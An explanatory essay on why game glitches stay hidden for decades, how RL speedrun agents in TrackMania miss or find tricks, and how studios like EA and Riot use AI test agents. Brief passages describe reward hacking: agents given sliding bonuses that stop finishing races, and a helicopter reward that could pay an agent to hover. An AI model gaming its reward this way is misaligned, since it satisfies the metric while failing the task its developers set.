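Partway through *The Wind Waker*, a magical barrier in a sunken castle blocks Link's way to the final dungeon. Zelda Dungeon's *After Nearly 15 Years, Barrier Skipping is Possible in The Wind Waker* explains that anyone who got past it early could skip two other dungeons. Players searched for a way past the barrier for about five years and offered at least $800 for one. Kotaku quotes a player who had seen a lot of fake videos of the skip.

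In August 2016, Girtana1 and LinkOscuro got through in the HD remaster using Item Sliding, a recently discovered glitch that exists only in that version and gives Link enormous speed. At first nobody understood how to repeat the skip. Girtana1 later did it again while a program recorded the controller inputs, and Kotaku reports that other players used this data to work out a method. According to Kotaku Australia, finding a consistent technique took about a year from the first success.

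Zelda Dungeon's article described the skip as impossible in the GameCube original because the barrier there is infinitely tall and wide. But in July 2019, *Speedrunners replicate 'Barrier Skip' glitch in The Legend of Zelda* (rawmeatcowboy, 2019) reported that players had managed it. They had found a way to fire unlimited arrows, and when there are enough arrows inside the castle, the game removes other objects to free memory. The arrows stay in memory when Link goes outside, so the barrier never appears and he can walk across the bridge, as Kotaku Australia explains. Players had previously assumed the barrier would always be there.

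### One Mario crash leads to another

*The Lost Levels* is the Japanese sequel to *Super Mario Bros.* On 13 March 2025, a casual player called Luigi's Sidekick posted a clip of the game crashing in the last level. GamesRadar's *Super Mario Bros 2 player crashes the game* reports that speedrunners eventually noticed the clip and realised they might be able to run their own code. By 29 March, they had a tool-assisted warp to the ending. The warp saves only 10 to 15 seconds because it works only in the final level.

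The cause is a mistake in how the game stores objects. Some objects, such as a long bar of fireballs, take up two slots in a list. If only one slot is free, the game uses memory past the end of the list as the second slot and overwrites the data there.

*Super Mario Bros.* has the same fault, so threecreepio, who had made the warp, checked whether he could use it there too. He writes on TASVideos that he was confident it wasn't possible. He chose the version for Nintendo's Japanese disk drive, partly because one of its glitched underwater levels contains many of the enemies he needed. From April to October 2025, he tried every arrangement of enemies he could get and gave up several times.

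By Christmas, other players had joined him, and the plan would work only if one Goomba, a small walking enemy, went right instead of left. While talking to the speedrunner Kosmic, threecreepio remembered that Buzzy Beetles replace Goombas once a player has finished the game. Buzzy Beetles turn to face the player when they land.

The beetle made the glitch work, but the processor then jumped to the graphics chip's registers, where the team could control very little. Another player, OnehundredthCoin, had been studying that chip to help people write more accurate emulators. He worked out that the height of a squid-like enemy could supply one instruction, and had an emulator try all 256 possible values. About 20 looked promising, and threecreepio compared each with the game's disassembled code. None gave the team proper control until a teammate suggested playing as Luigi, which moves the resulting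 change by one byte. Fifteen minutes after testing one of the new options, they could run any code.

The exhaustive search covered only 256 cases, and people had to spend months working out what to search before they could run it. HotHardware's *New Super Mario Bros Ace Trick Discovered After 40 Years* gives 5 minutes 15 seconds as the fastest time for finishing the game with the glitch, which is slower than finishing it normally.

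### A program that crashed Tetris first

In NES *Tetris*, the blocks eventually fall faster than the controls can normally move them across the screen. Guinness World Records' *First player to reach the killscreen in Tetris (NES)* says that at the first world championship, in 2010, people assumed nobody could play past level 29. Players got much further with a technique called rolling. *You weren't supposed to get this far* (2023), a MetaFilter post, dates the technique to 2020.

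According to Tom's Hardware, Greg Cannon's program StackRabbit reached level 237 of NES Tetris in 2021 before the game crashed. Players calculated that flaws in the scoring code could cause a crash from level 155. On 21 December 2023, 13-year-old Willis Gibson became the first person to crash the game, on level 157 with 6,850,560 points.

StackRabbit could reach the crash just by playing well, which its developer had built it to do. A program looking for the *Super Mario Bros.* glitch would not have had that advantage. Even so, StackRabbit passed more than 80 levels on which a crash was possible, because the level where the crash happens depends on how the game has gone. A tester who saw only that run would have greatly overestimated how long a person had to survive to reach a crash.

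### Records that fall in steps

A late find usually appears on a graph of record times as a sudden drop after a long, nearly flat stretch. For example, wrong warping cut *Ocarina of Time*'s any% record by more than half, to 21 minutes, in 2012. Over roughly the next seven years, players took off only about four more minutes. After the discovery of SRM in late 2019, the record fell below eight minutes in about a year.

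The savings in the tool-assisted 120-star run of *Super Mario 64* were just as uneven. The 2026 version is 7 minutes 19 seconds faster than the 2012 one. According to the times TASVideos lists for individual stars, more than 40 improved by less than a second, while seven account for roughly a third of the total saving. The biggest drop, from 71.03 seconds to 41.83, came in a snowy level where Mario has to collect 100 coins. By stepping in and out of range of an enemy called a Moneybag on certain frames, he duplicates it until there are about 30, all carrying coins, which saves more time than more efficient movement alone could have.

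The A Button Challenge has had similar breakthroughs. According to Ukikipedia, the minimum number of jump button presses for 120 stars fell from about 212 in August 2013 to 118 four months later, and eventually to 13. For a run that only reaches the ending, one of the biggest obstacles was a pole that Mario can't let go of without pressing the button. Automaton's *Super Mario 64 was just beaten without pressing the A button* reports that the solution dates from 2018, when players found that a calculation error in the Wii version makes some floating platforms rise very slowly. In May 2024, a player called Marbler finished the game without pressing the button, in a run that took more than 86 hours. GamesRadar's *The most infamous challenge in Mario speedrunning has a new strat* describes another find that cut one level of the challenge from nearly 26 hours to 59 seconds.

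A game can still have undiscovered glitches after its speedrun record has plateaued. On 31 October 2026, Niftski finished *Super Mario Bros.* in 4 minutes 54.299 seconds. That is only two frames slower than the best tool-assisted run under the same controller rules, according to PlayGround.ru's *В двух кадрах от абсолютного идеала*. His time shows how well people can perform the known route, but it is little guide to glitches nobody has tried. Earlier that year, threecreepio's team had found theirs in the disk version of the same game.

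### What delays discovery

Some glitches need a combination of actions that nobody would try by chance. A story skip in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* takes about 30 precise steps (Messina, 2026). The steps include winning $10,000 betting on horses, duplicating the game's script and sinking a bike in a lake eight times. Eventually the world turns into a black void, and the player can jump to the end of the story. The record with this method is 53 minutes 46 seconds. Players had already found similar skips in two re-releases, so they knew that one might exist.

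An even clearer example comes from *Metal Gear Solid* (1998), though it is probably a forgotten developer tool rather than a glitch. PlayGround.ru's *В оригинальной Metal Gear Solid обнаружили скрытую возможность управлять танком* reports that a second player can drive an enemy tank after entering a 14-step button code. If each step could be any of ten buttons, there would be 100 trillion possible codes, and a million people each trying one random code every second would need about three years to try that many. A reader's comment under the article says that modders found the code by analysing the game's program, which is much more plausible than a lucky guess.

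The steps leading to a glitch also tend to bring no reward, or even to look like mistakes. The crash in *The Lost Levels* happened as Mario fell into lava while touching a wall. Speedrunners try to avoid lava, and falling in usually ends the attempt, so a casual player may have been more likely to discover the crash.

In other cases, the normal method works well enough that players have no reason to look for another. In the 2026 *Ocarina of Time* glitch, Link uses a bottled item just as a hitbox, the invisible area that registers an attack, is disappearing. This overwrites the game's damage values, so he can beat the dragon Volvagia without the hammer he normally needs. Most players already have the hammer by that fight. GamesRadar's *After 28 years, new Zelda* reports that the trick saves a few minutes in one speedrunning category and also works in *Majora's Mask*.

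Players also need tools and technical knowledge to work out what happened. Girtana1 needed a record of his inputs to explain the barrier skip, and the *Super Mario Bros.* team needed a modified game for checking enemy positions, a disassembly and a detailed understanding of the graphics chip. Some of this knowledge didn't exist when people began looking for glitches in these games.

Finally, people stop looking when they believe something is impossible. They may have reasoned correctly about the wrong question, as with the infinitely tall barrier. The belief can also come from past failures. It is natural to think that a game experts have studied for 40 years can't have a major glitch left, and threecreepio thought so too but checked anyway.

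Within days of the *Ocarina of Time* remake's launch in 2026, players had found ways to jump endlessly and get into areas that Link isn't supposed to visit as a child, GamesRadar+ reports. They found these exploits quickly because decades of experience with the original had taught them what to try. These were probably among the easier exploits to find, so the remake may still contain others that will take years.

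### Do millions of hours of play amount to thorough testing?

Millions of people can play a game without testing it thoroughly. Somebody will almost immediately run into the faults that turn up in ordinary play, but faults that depend on unusual combinations can go unnoticed because most players do similar things.

Suppose ten million people play a game, and a glitch requires five unusual actions in the same session. If one player in 50 would take each action, and the actions are independent, then one player in 50⁵, or about 312 million, would take all five. The expected number of players who trigger the glitch is about 0.03. More hours of play would help only if people tried new things instead of repeating their usual route.

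The actions may not be independent, since a player who does one strange thing is more likely to do another. A few curious people can therefore be more useful as testers than millions of ordinary players. But a player who triggers the glitch still has to recognise it, record it and show it to someone who understands it. Other players may have crashed *The Lost Levels* in the same way before 2025 and simply restarted the game.

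A harmless detail in *Metal Gear Solid 2* (2001) shows how easily this kind of knowledge gets lost. In 2026, a player who had known the game for over 20 years was astonished to see a pipe fall off a wall when he peered round a particular corner. Gameblog's *« Je pensais avoir tout vu » 25 ans plus tard* reports that other veterans had never seen it either, but some people remembered it from their first playthrough or from childhood.

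A glitch that millions of people miss for decades usually doesn't matter much in a single-player game, and the *Super Mario Bros.* glitch doesn't even save time. Such a glitch is more likely to matter in an online game, where one player's exploit can affect everyone else.

### The glitches nobody has found

All these cases have the same selection problem, because we only know about glitches that somebody found. This makes it hard to say how long a glitch usually stays hidden. Imagine a game with 100 glitches, of which players find 60 in the first year and 20 over the next four decades. The average delay for those 80 leaves out the 20 that nobody has found, which are probably the hardest to find. The average is even more misleading for newer games, because a glitch in a game released in 2020 can't yet have taken 30 years to find.

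People also search for glitches mostly in famous games. Glagowski (2025) reports that Kosmic reached glitched levels in *The Lost Levels* in October 2025, a few months after the crash drew speedrunners' attention to the game. One commenter on TASVideos said 75 people were behind the 120-star *Super Mario 64* run, and another wished that other games' runs got as much feedback. An obscure game from 1996 may have just as many glitches, but few people are still looking for them.

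A 30-year-old glitch has the best chance of being noticed in a Mario or Zelda game, and news sites are more likely to report it if readers know the game, so these cases are not evidence that the two series are unusually buggy. They do show that players can miss serious faults despite decades of intense play, but we can't use them to estimate how many faults remain or what share of games have them.

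## Hobby speedrun agents and the glitches they miss

Hobbyists train RL agents to finish games as fast as possible, often games where players have already found many tricks. Anyone can compare an agent's discoveries with those tricks, which isn't possible in a new game whose bugs nobody has listed.

The racing game *TrackMania* is a good test because its players have raced the same official tracks for years. A spreadsheet by Link, DarkLink and colleagues, with entries up to mid-2024, compares human records on 65 tracks with tool-assisted ones. The human records add up to 6,465 seconds and the tool-assisted ones to 3,188, or about half. Most of the difference comes from other routes and glitches rather than more precise driving. Where the spreadsheet also gives a tool-assisted time for the route people take, it is usually less than a second faster than the human record. For example, igntuL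 (2021), in *[TAS] E01-Obstacle in 23.10 (-20.47) by JaV & igntuL & ins*, used a glitch called noseboost to finish a track in 23.10 seconds, compared with a human record of 43.57.

### Yosh's agents

The video maker Yosh has trained *TrackMania* agents since 2020. Hall of Dreams' *Trackmania I* (2024), a history of such projects, describes how one of Yosh's agents learned the neo-slide, a trick for keeping speed round sharp corners. The driver steers fully, stops steering for a split second, then steers again while braking. People learn it easily once somebody explains it. The agent had almost certainly done it by accident during hundreds of hours of training, but a bad neo-slide is slower than none, so the training didn't encourage it to repeat the trick.

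Yosh therefore gave the agent a large bonus for neo-slides, whether they helped or not. The Autopian's *How a YouTuber Spent Years Teaching AI How to Beat Him* describes the car snaking down the straights to collect its reward. Once the agent had mastered the move, Yosh removed the bonus, and the agent gradually stopped sliding except where it saved time.

The agent's best time on the simplest of three custom maps was 29.00 seconds. Wirtual, a professional commentator with over ten thousand hours in the game, needed more than ten hours to beat it with a time of 28.98. But players quickly found shortcuts on all three maps that the agent had apparently never used. The maps had no checkpoints between start and finish to force cars to follow the road.

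Yosh later trained an agent on A01, the game's first track. Dexerto's *YouTuber uses AI to shatter Trackmania’s untouchable record* reports that it was within hundredths of a second of the human record after 400 hours. It then beat the record, and Yosh added other tools to go further:

| Run on A01 | Time in seconds |
|---|---:|
| Human record when Yosh began | 23.79 |
| Agent alone | 23.75 |
| Agent with a program that sets the best drift angle | 23.72 |
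| Tool-assisted run on the human route, 2023 | 23.66 |
| Agent trained section by section, plus brute-force search | 23.64 |
| Tool-assisted run on any route, 2023 | 17.61 |

The brute-force search turned up a slight misalignment between two pieces of road. The seam can bounce the car just enough to start a downhill jump early and carry more speed. With this bounce, Yosh's run beat the tool-assisted run on the same route, but it was still six seconds slower than the tool-assisted run that could take any route.

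### Linesight and two smaller projects

Linesight, an open-source project, says its agents have beaten ten of twelve world records in the official campaign. It labels all its runs as tool-assisted and bars them from the official leaderboards. The claimed records show that RL agents can drive extremely well, but a faster time doesn't mean the agent found a new trick, since it may just have driven a known route more precisely.

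The agent sees a 160-by-120-pixel greyscale image of the game and earns reward for the distance it covers along a reference line. According to Hall of Dreams, it finished the map ESL-Hockolicious in 54.06 seconds after 80 hours of training at nine times normal game speed, or about a month of non-stop driving. That time would have tied for 20th place among runs without shortcuts, on a map that thousands of skilled players had raced. Linesight's *Getting started* says that the agent takes about 500,000 steps to finish the map for the first time, typically reaches the low 54s after 3 to 5 million, and then improves more slowly. Three per cent of its training actions are random, and it relies on these to discover improvements.

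In *QWOP*, players control a sprinter's thighs and calves separately. GamerTweak reports that, after about 40 hours of training, an agent ran 100 metres in 47.34 seconds, against a human best of 48.34. It used an upward leg swing for extra momentum, as the top human players do. It trained partly on human play, so this isn't good evidence that an agent would discover the swing by itself.

A developer posting as DIAMBRA_AIArena reported a clearer case of unaided discovery, in which an RL agent found a sequence of moves that made a scripted opponent let the time run out. The developer suggested that game designers could use such agents to find and remove loopholes in their computer-controlled opponents.

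| Trick | How the agent came to use it |
|---|---|
| Neo-slide in *TrackMania* | Yosh paid a temporary bonus for it |
| Best drift angle on A01 | Yosh added a helper program |
| Seam in the road on A01 | Brute-force search found it |
| Shortcuts on Yosh's three maps | Players found them, and the agent apparently never used them |
| Route behind the 17.61-second run on A01 | Yosh's runs didn't use it |
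| Leg swing in *QWOP* | The agent trained partly on human play |
| Running out the clock against a scripted opponent | The agent found it unaided |

### Paying for progress

Most of these projects reward a speedrun agent for progress along the way. A single reward at the finish, based on time, would be simpler, but an untrained agent would almost never get that far. When it did, the reward wouldn't show which of its thousands of actions had helped.

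Rulka's *Configuration Guide* documents the settings of a project based on Linesight's code. The default reward is

reward = 0.01 × metres advanced along the centre of the road − 0.0012 × milliseconds taken

Any complete lap covers the same centre line, so the total reward for a race depends only on time, and each second saved adds 1.2. During the race, however, driving the wrong way or stopping to set up a trick immediately reduces the agent's reward. Rulka also ends an attempt if the car makes no progress for two seconds, which saves a lot of computing time but rules out any setup that involves reversing for three seconds.

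An RL agent can also stumble on a glitch and have no reason to repeat it, because the glitch earns no extra reward. Cook, Charity and colleagues (2025) point out in *We Call This Controller Skip* that even speedrunners often don't see what a new glitch is good for. But speedrunners can show it to other players, who may find a use for it later.

### Gains beyond the horizon

Many RL agents discount future rewards, so a reward counts for less the longer it takes to arrive. If the discount is 1 per cent per decision and the agent makes 20 decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for 13 per cent of its full value.

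Rulka's agent estimates the reward it will collect over the next seven seconds and ignores any reward after that. Unless the finish is close, the time penalty over those seven seconds is 8.4 whatever the agent does, so it tries to get as far along the road as possible.

Suppose a setup loses two seconds now but saves five in a part of the track more than seven seconds away. It saves three seconds overall, which is worth 3.6 in reward. But if the car normally drives at 50 metres a second, the agent only sees that it will cover 100 metres less, which lowers its reward by 1.0. The agent would learn to avoid the setup even after performing it by accident and benefiting from it.

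A longer horizon would fix this but makes ordinary driving harder to learn. In Rulka's *Temporal Mini-Race Duration*, an agent with a 14-second horizon had a best time of 26.87 seconds on A01 after 55 minutes of training. Agents with horizons of 7 and 3.5 seconds reached 24.85 and 24.74 seconds. Each horizon had only one run, and the 14-second agent might have caught up with more training.

### Timing and missing controls

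*TrackMania* simulates the car's movement 100 times a second, but Rulka's agent holds each action for five of those steps, so it can't release the steering for less than a twentieth of a second. Yosh's A01 agent also made 20 decisions a second. According to Dexerto, this kept it from holding the best drift angle, which is why Yosh wrote the helper program.

Deciding more often makes an agent's search longer. A one-second setup takes 20 decisions at Rulka's rate and 100 if the agent decides on every step. Rulka recommends acting every three or four steps on technical sections, but warns that finer control slows data collection.

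The same problem affects research on other games. Cook and colleagues note that *Super Mario Bros.* runs at about 60 frames a second, but a well-known competition for Mario agents used only 25 decisions a second. An agent acting at that rate can't perform a trick that requires an input on one exact frame.

Researchers also leave out controls that seem irrelevant. Speedrunners of *Resident Evil 7* open the graphics menu several times during a run to change the frame rate limit. Cook and colleagues know of no game-playing agent that could change the game's settings. In other cases, the glitch doesn't exist in the agent's version of the game. The *Pac-Man* competitions of the 2010s used a researcher's remake, so no agent could reach the original game's broken final level.

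### What the agent can't see

Missing information has slowed *TrackMania* agents. An early agent observed only 19 distances to the edges of the road, so it couldn't detect the road past the next corner. In a 2023 thesis, Neinders gave an agent the curve of the road ahead, and its time on a test track fell from 44.4 seconds to 38.4. An average human player took 37.0 seconds. More recent agents get much more information. A *TrackMania* library available on PyPI in 2026 gives its agent the shape of the road, 60 values describing the car and its physics, and 29 more about the driving situation.

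Those values help with driving, but a glitch may depend on something else. Rulka's agent receives its last five actions, which cover only a quarter of a second. If a trick depends on what the car did two seconds earlier, the agent can't tell a correct setup from a failed one unless the difference still shows in the car's movement or surroundings. In *Super Mario World*, the credits glitch depends on which memory slot holds the P-Switch, and an agent that reads only the screen can't see the slot directly.

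An agent trained on a single track can partly compensate for not seeing a misaligned seam by learning that the car gains speed when it hits a certain spot at a certain angle. It still has to hit that spot often enough to learn this.

### Ten correct steps in a row

Exploration also tends to end too early. All of Rulka's actions are random at first, but only 10 per cent are random after 300,000 frames and 3 per cent after 3 million. If Linesight uses a similar schedule, it does most of its random driving before it first reaches the finish. After that, it mostly makes small changes to a route that already works.

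Suppose a glitch needs ten exact actions in a row, with ten choices at each step, and only the last one brings a reward. A random attempt succeeds with probability

(1/10)¹⁰ = 1 in 10 billion

At 20 decisions a second, an attempt takes half a second. Linesight's 80 hours on Hockolicious at nine times normal speed would allow about 5.2 million attempts. Even if every attempt started in the right place and all the actions were random, the chance that any of them would succeed is about 1 in 1,900.

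The odds are far worse for a trained agent that takes a random action only 3 per cent of the time. If its policy never chooses any of the ten actions, each one has a probability of 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003, and the whole sequence has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻²⁶, which is too low for more computing power to overcome.

If the program received confirmation of each correct action and could reload the game from that point, it would need an average of ten random tries per step, or 100 in total. A temporary bonus like Yosh's has a similar effect because it rewards the agent for part of a trick before the trick saves any time, but somebody has to know the trick before they can reward it.

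### Bonuses that backfire

A bonus can worsen an agent's results even when it rewards a known trick. Rulka's *Engineered rewards (speedslide, neoslide)* describes agents on A01 that earned 0.01 for each step of a neo-slide or a speedslide, a controlled slide that gains speed when the car is already fast. After four hours, their best time was 24.94 seconds, compared with 24.53 without the bonuses. They also took 19 minutes to finish their first test race, compared with 8 without the bonuses.

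When Rulka resumed training an already capable agent with bonuses of 0.1 per step, the agent stopped finishing test races. This may have been an unhelpful kind of reward hacking. At twenty steps a second, the bonus for sliding alone earns 2.0 per second. That exceeds the default reward's time penalty of 1.2, so the agent can keep gaining reward by sliding and never finishing.

Unlike Yosh, Rulka kept giving the bonuses throughout the run. That may explain why Yosh's method worked and Rulka's didn't, although they used different agents on different tracks and Rulka compared only single runs.

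Hall of Dreams suggests teaching speedslides without a bonus by training the agent first on faster tracks, where speedslides are easier, and then on A01. An agent trained only on A01 would have trouble discovering the trick, because the human record there required two speedslides, both at barely sufficient speed. However, training on many tracks can produce weak results. An agent called PedroAI trained for 169 days and finished 100 official maps, but its average result on almost all of them was worse than a bronze medal.

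### Tricks that agents found anyway

Yosh's agent beat the record on A01 without the helper program, which is some evidence against this pessimism about the track. Dexerto doesn't report whether the agent used both speedslides or received a bonus for them, so it may have had help with the trick. Still, a good policy doesn't need ten lucky actions in a row if each small improvement in a slide saves a little time.

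The seam, a flaw in the road, is the strongest example of a find that people had missed. Players had raced A01 for many years, and tool-assisted players had optimized it input by input, before a search based on the agent's driving revealed it. Theseam was easier to find because it lay on the normal route and its effect showed almost immediately. A glitch that required driving the wrong way first would have been much harder to find.

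It isn't clear whether people can use the seam. Rollin lowered the human record to 23.78 seconds in August 2025, but Dexerto treats this as a separate achievement. Cook and colleagues mention that people have learned to perform some *Super Mario Bros.* tricks that once seemed possible only with tools, so a find that looks too precise for people today may become useful later.

A language model with access to the source code might avoid much of the random search by working out which actions matter. *GBQA* offers limited support for this. Access to documents and code helped the best model, but the benchmark didn't test exact timing.

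Famous deep glitches would also be a poor test of such a model, because it may have learned the published steps in training. A fairer test would use a glitch discovered after the model's training cutoff, or change the game's memory layout so that the published steps no longer work.

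## Using test agents in game production

A studio's game changes almost daily until release, so its testers need agents they can repair quickly, whereas hobbyists can train an agent for weeks because an old *TrackMania* track never changes. Gillberg and colleagues give one of the few detailed accounts of using agents to test games in production. They added RL to EA's tests of *Battlefield 2042*, a multiplayer shooter, and *Dead Space* (2023), a single-player horror game.

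### A scripted bot with a learned pilot

EA already had a system of scripted bots called AutoPlayers. A tester gives each bot an objective, such as moving to a place, defending it, or finding and attacking enemies, and can also make the bot passive or invincible. Rules in the code handle the details. For example, how a bot fights an enemy depends on the distance between them and the range of the bot's weapon. The system's locomotion component turns a planned path into control inputs, with separate versions for walking, driving a tank and flying a helicopter.

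The helicopter version caused trouble. Testers wanted to confirm that helicopters could reach every intended place without getting stuck, but early in development even expert players found the helicopters very difficult to steer. The developers also kept changing how they flew, and nobody had time to rewrite the control code properly after each change. *Dead Space* had a similar problem in its zero-gravity sections, where the character can move and turn in any direction and drifts because of inertia.

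Gillberg and colleagues replaced only the locomotion code for these two cases. In *Battlefield 2042*, a bot walks to the helicopter under the usual rules, and a neural network takes over the controls once the bot is in the pilot's seat. AutoPlayers still sets the destination, so the network only has to learn to fly the helicopter, not to play the rest of the game.

### Prototype, test range, full game

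In the first of three stages, the team built a simple prototype in Unity, a widely used game engine, because the real game was still too unstable. The prototype's helicopter had the same controls as the real one but not exactly the same thrust or turning radius. It was similar enough for the team to choose the agent's observations, rewards and network size.

The second stage was a test range built in the real game's engine. For *Battlefield 2042*, this was a flat level with the real helicopter but no textures or objects to hit, so the computers could run many more agents at a higher speed. A team that trained agents on images couldn't simplify the level like this, because the full game would then look unfamiliar to the agents. The setup from the prototype needed very little tuning on either game's test range. The third stage was the full game.

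The agent observed the positions of its next two waypoints, its speed, acceleration and orientation, and, in the helicopter, its height above the ground. It had five controls. In the helicopter these were throttle, pitch, yaw, roll and fire, and in *Dead Space* forward and sideways movement replaced throttle and fire. At each step it received

reward = α/d + βφ + γδ + ψ (on reaching the waypoint)

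Here d is the agent's distance from the straight line between the last waypoint and the next one, so the first term rewards it for staying on course. φ runs from −1 to 1 and measures how directly the agent faces the waypoint. δ is how much closer the agent has come to the waypoint since the last step, and it is negative if the agent has moved away. The team can adjust the weights α, β, γ and ψ. Helicopter agents also lost reward for flying sideways or upside down, which often ends in a crash.

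This reward could be open to the unhelpful kind of reward hacking. The δ term cancels out if an agent shuffles back and forth, as in EA's Exploit level, but the first two terms add reward on every step. A helicopter that hovered on the line and faced the waypoint could keep collecting reward without reaching it. Gillberg and colleagues don't say whether any agent did this.

The first term also discourages detours, so these agents are less likely than EA's curiosity-driven explorers to find a strange route by chance. They were meant to reach places that the scripted bots couldn't. A tester would learn of a fault when a helicopter that normally flies well failed to reach its destination.

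### 250 agents or seven

*Battlefield 2042* already supports many players in one match, so the team could run 250 agents at once on five game servers. *Dead Space* supports one player, and changing that would have taken extra engineering, so the team could run only seven agents. If every agent acts at the same rate, *Dead Space* needs about 36 days to produce as much experience as *Battlefield 2042* produces in one day.

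Gillberg and colleagues preferred proximal policy optimization (PPO) to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) because SAC's training was less stable. SAC needs far fewer interactions with the game, an advantage when data is so limited, because it keeps learning from experience stored from earlier versions of the policy. PPO discards its experience after each update. But a team may have to repeat SAC's training several times before getting a good agent. If SAC needed a fifth as much experience per run as PPO but only one run in ten succeeded, it would need twice as much in total. Gillberg and colleagues don't publish how often SAC failed.

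The choice of algorithm depends on the task. The *NHL 26* agents used SAC successfully, but they faced only a goalie and finished training within three hours, so repeating a failed run would have taken little time.

### Costs and results

The biggest difficulty was keeping up with changes to the game. Gillberg and colleagues call it virtually impossible to train agents directly on code that other people are changing. They advise making a separate copy of the most stable version and accepting no updates until training has worked once. The team will still almost certainly have to retrain the agent later, and may also have to adjust its observations and rewards.

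Attempts to save time also caused problems. When the team ran the game faster than normal, the physics engine failed and parked helicopters fell through the ground. Players would never see that fault, so reporting it would waste the developers' time. The team also tried imitation learning, but the helicopters were still so hard to fly that good demonstrations were difficult to record, and any change to the game would have made the recordings obsolete.

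A finished agent also has to be fast. EA's existing bots decide what to do in less than 100 microseconds, and the team treated that as the limit. At that limit, a hundred bots deciding one after another would take 10 milliseconds, more than half of a frame at 60 frames a second. The team therefore kept its networks to at most about a million parameters.

The paper's main result is that adding RL to a scripted test system is possible but difficult. EA's testers got access to the trained agents, but the paper gives no bug counts, success rates or hours saved, so it doesn't show whether the agents were worth the effort.

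In a summary of its 2023 research, EA cautioned that RL isn't always the best or most practical technique for game teams, because it demands expert knowledge and training can take days. In one comparison, an imitation learner trained in 20 minutes, while an RL agent took five hours and succeeded about as often. For ground vehicles in *Battlefield 2042*, researchers cut the average time to complete a path by 39 per cent without machine learning, by having the scripted drivers follow smooth curves.

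### A procedure for a studio

EA's experience and Riot's work on Buddy, its quest-testing agent, suggest the following order of work:

1. Choose a narrow task that scripts handle badly and that has a clear test of success, such as landing a helicopter. Do this early, because some of the changes that RL requires are easy at the start of production and virtually impossible later.

2. Give the agent the state and actions it needs. Every reward should depend on something the agent can observe. If a helicopter loses reward for hitting the ground but can't observe its height, the penalty looks random and disrupts training. Gillberg and colleagues would rather include too many observations than too few, as long as collecting them doesn't slow the game. A language model needs a set of tools instead, along with reports of what each action did.

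3. Pick the simplest type of agent that can do the task. A scripted bot is best for a fixed routine, and imitation learning suits a skill that people can demonstrate. RL makes sense when the control problem is difficult and attempts are cheap. A language model is better at following quest instructions and noticing when they are wrong.

4. Set a budget that includes failed runs and the time people need to check reports. Maniar and Banatt found that the median cost of a Buddy run varied from 49 cents with the cheapest model to $13.60 with GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, 1,000 runs would cost between $490 and $13,600. The cheapest model finished the game in only one of its two attempts, though, while Astra finished in both.

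5. Have a person review the findings. The reviewer first has to decide whether the game or the agent is at fault. If a helicopter can't reach a hilltop, testers can send it to a similar point on the empty test range. If it succeeds there, something in the full level is probably causing the problem, although the agent may just not know how to avoid obstacles.

6. Turn confirmed bugs into regression tests. For an exploit, the test should repeat the steps and pass only if they no longer work. It also needs to allow for small changes in the game. Some of the scripts that Riot made from Buddy's runs failed because they looked for an item in one particular inventory slot.

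7. Retrain the agent after changes to the game, and test the training setup regularly even when nobody needs a new agent. A studio that waits until the old agent fails may find that the setup no longer works either. Language models don't need retraining, but programmers still have to maintain their tools and scripts.

The time the fifth step takes depends heavily on precision. Suppose a tester takes ten minutes to check a report. At the precision Astra achieved in Riot's test, nearly every check would confirm a bug. In *GBQA*, people accepted about a third of the reports, so at that rate the tester would need about 30 minutes to confirm each real bug.

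A human tester with ordinary tools may also be the better choice. In *Creating test automation feedback loops with agents and GameDriver* (AI and Games Conference, 2026), the consultant Andrew Fray argues that traditional automated tests are still faster, more specific and more accountable than AI testers. He does use coding agents to write such tests, for example by having an agent search a project's history for bug fixes that deserve a regression test. Fray works in test automation, so he has a professional interest in this view, but his method avoids paying for a model every time a test runs.

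### Which companies use them

In 2022, the head of Xbox Game Studios, Matt Booty, said he dreamed of running 10,000 copies of a game overnight with an AI tester in each and getting a report in the morning. What companies have described since is more modest:

| Company | What the agents do | Stage | Published bug counts or savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA | Fly helicopters and move in zero gravity | Trial in two productions | None |
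| EA | Look for ways to score in *NHL 26* | Research on an outdated version | Six known exploits found again |
| Riot | Complete quests and report bugs | Research on an unpublished game | 31 of 48 planted bugs found |
| King | Predict the difficulty of *Candy Crush* levels | Routine use | Not meant to find bugs |
| Supercell | Test the balance of *mo.co* updates | Routine use | No count of exploits |
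| Square Enix | Play from the screen image with a controller | Demonstration, with a target for 2027 | None |
| modl.ai and Side | Carry out test instructions and report issues | Preparing commercial pilots | A claim of "10x", without measurements |

The two companies that routinely use test agents use them mainly to test difficulty and balance. Designers can compare the resulting numbers from one version to the next and decide what to change. A bug report is only useful if it is true, so a studio that uses agents to find bugs has to trust them more or check their work more carefully.

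Buddy revealed real faults in *Dogwood*'s navigation mesh, which the developers then repaired. Maniar and Banatt expect the method to work for thousands of quests, because a studio pays for the language model only once per quest. They don't claim that Buddy tests any of Riot's live games.

Square Enix plans to automate 70 per cent of its debugging and quality assurance (QA, the industry's name for testing) tasks by the end of 2027, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Square Enix says it wants generative AI to be doing 70%*. More than ten people are working on the project, including Square Enix engineers and University of Tokyo researchers.

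The target is difficult to assess because it is a share of tasks, not of working time. If 70 of 100 tasks take ten minutes each and the other 30 take two hours each, automating all the short ones would meet the target but save only 16 per cent of the hours, and the company could still need most of its testers.

In August 2026, Square Enix showed a tool based on Google's Gemini model. Automaton's *Square Enix debuts AI-powered QA testing platform* (2026) describes a video in which the AI checked a map and controlled a character by itself. Takeshi Aramaki, who heads the company's AI and engine development division, said developers needed an AI that could listen to the game, watch small changes on the screen and understand the situation. The company has also received a government subsidy for a platform that would automate everything from designing tests to checking text. Automaton thinks this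 platform is very likely the tool shown in the video. The demonstration gives little indication of how close the company is to 70 per cent.

The testing company modl.ai sells a similar tool that needs no access to a game's source code. A tester describes a task in ordinary language, the AI carries it out, and a second part of the system looks for problems in the recording. The tester then decides which problems to report. Expert Reviews' *Side and Modl.ai's partnership is about to change the QA game* reports that modl.ai has signed a six-month agreement with Side, a company that has tested games for about 30 years, to develop the product and run commercial pilots. Side's chief commercial officer, Martin McBride, said the company had never really found tools that met its needs in that time. The pilot results would provide good data for a fair comparison if Side published them.

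Gillberg and colleagues list Ubisoft's *Roller Champions* and Tencent's *Honor of Kings* among the few examples of RL in game production. Those projects trained agents to play the games, so they don't show that either company uses such agents to find bugs. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) is closer to real test work. It tested its TITAN agent on 20 tasks, some with more than 20 steps, from two online role-playing games, and had three professional testers do the same tasks.

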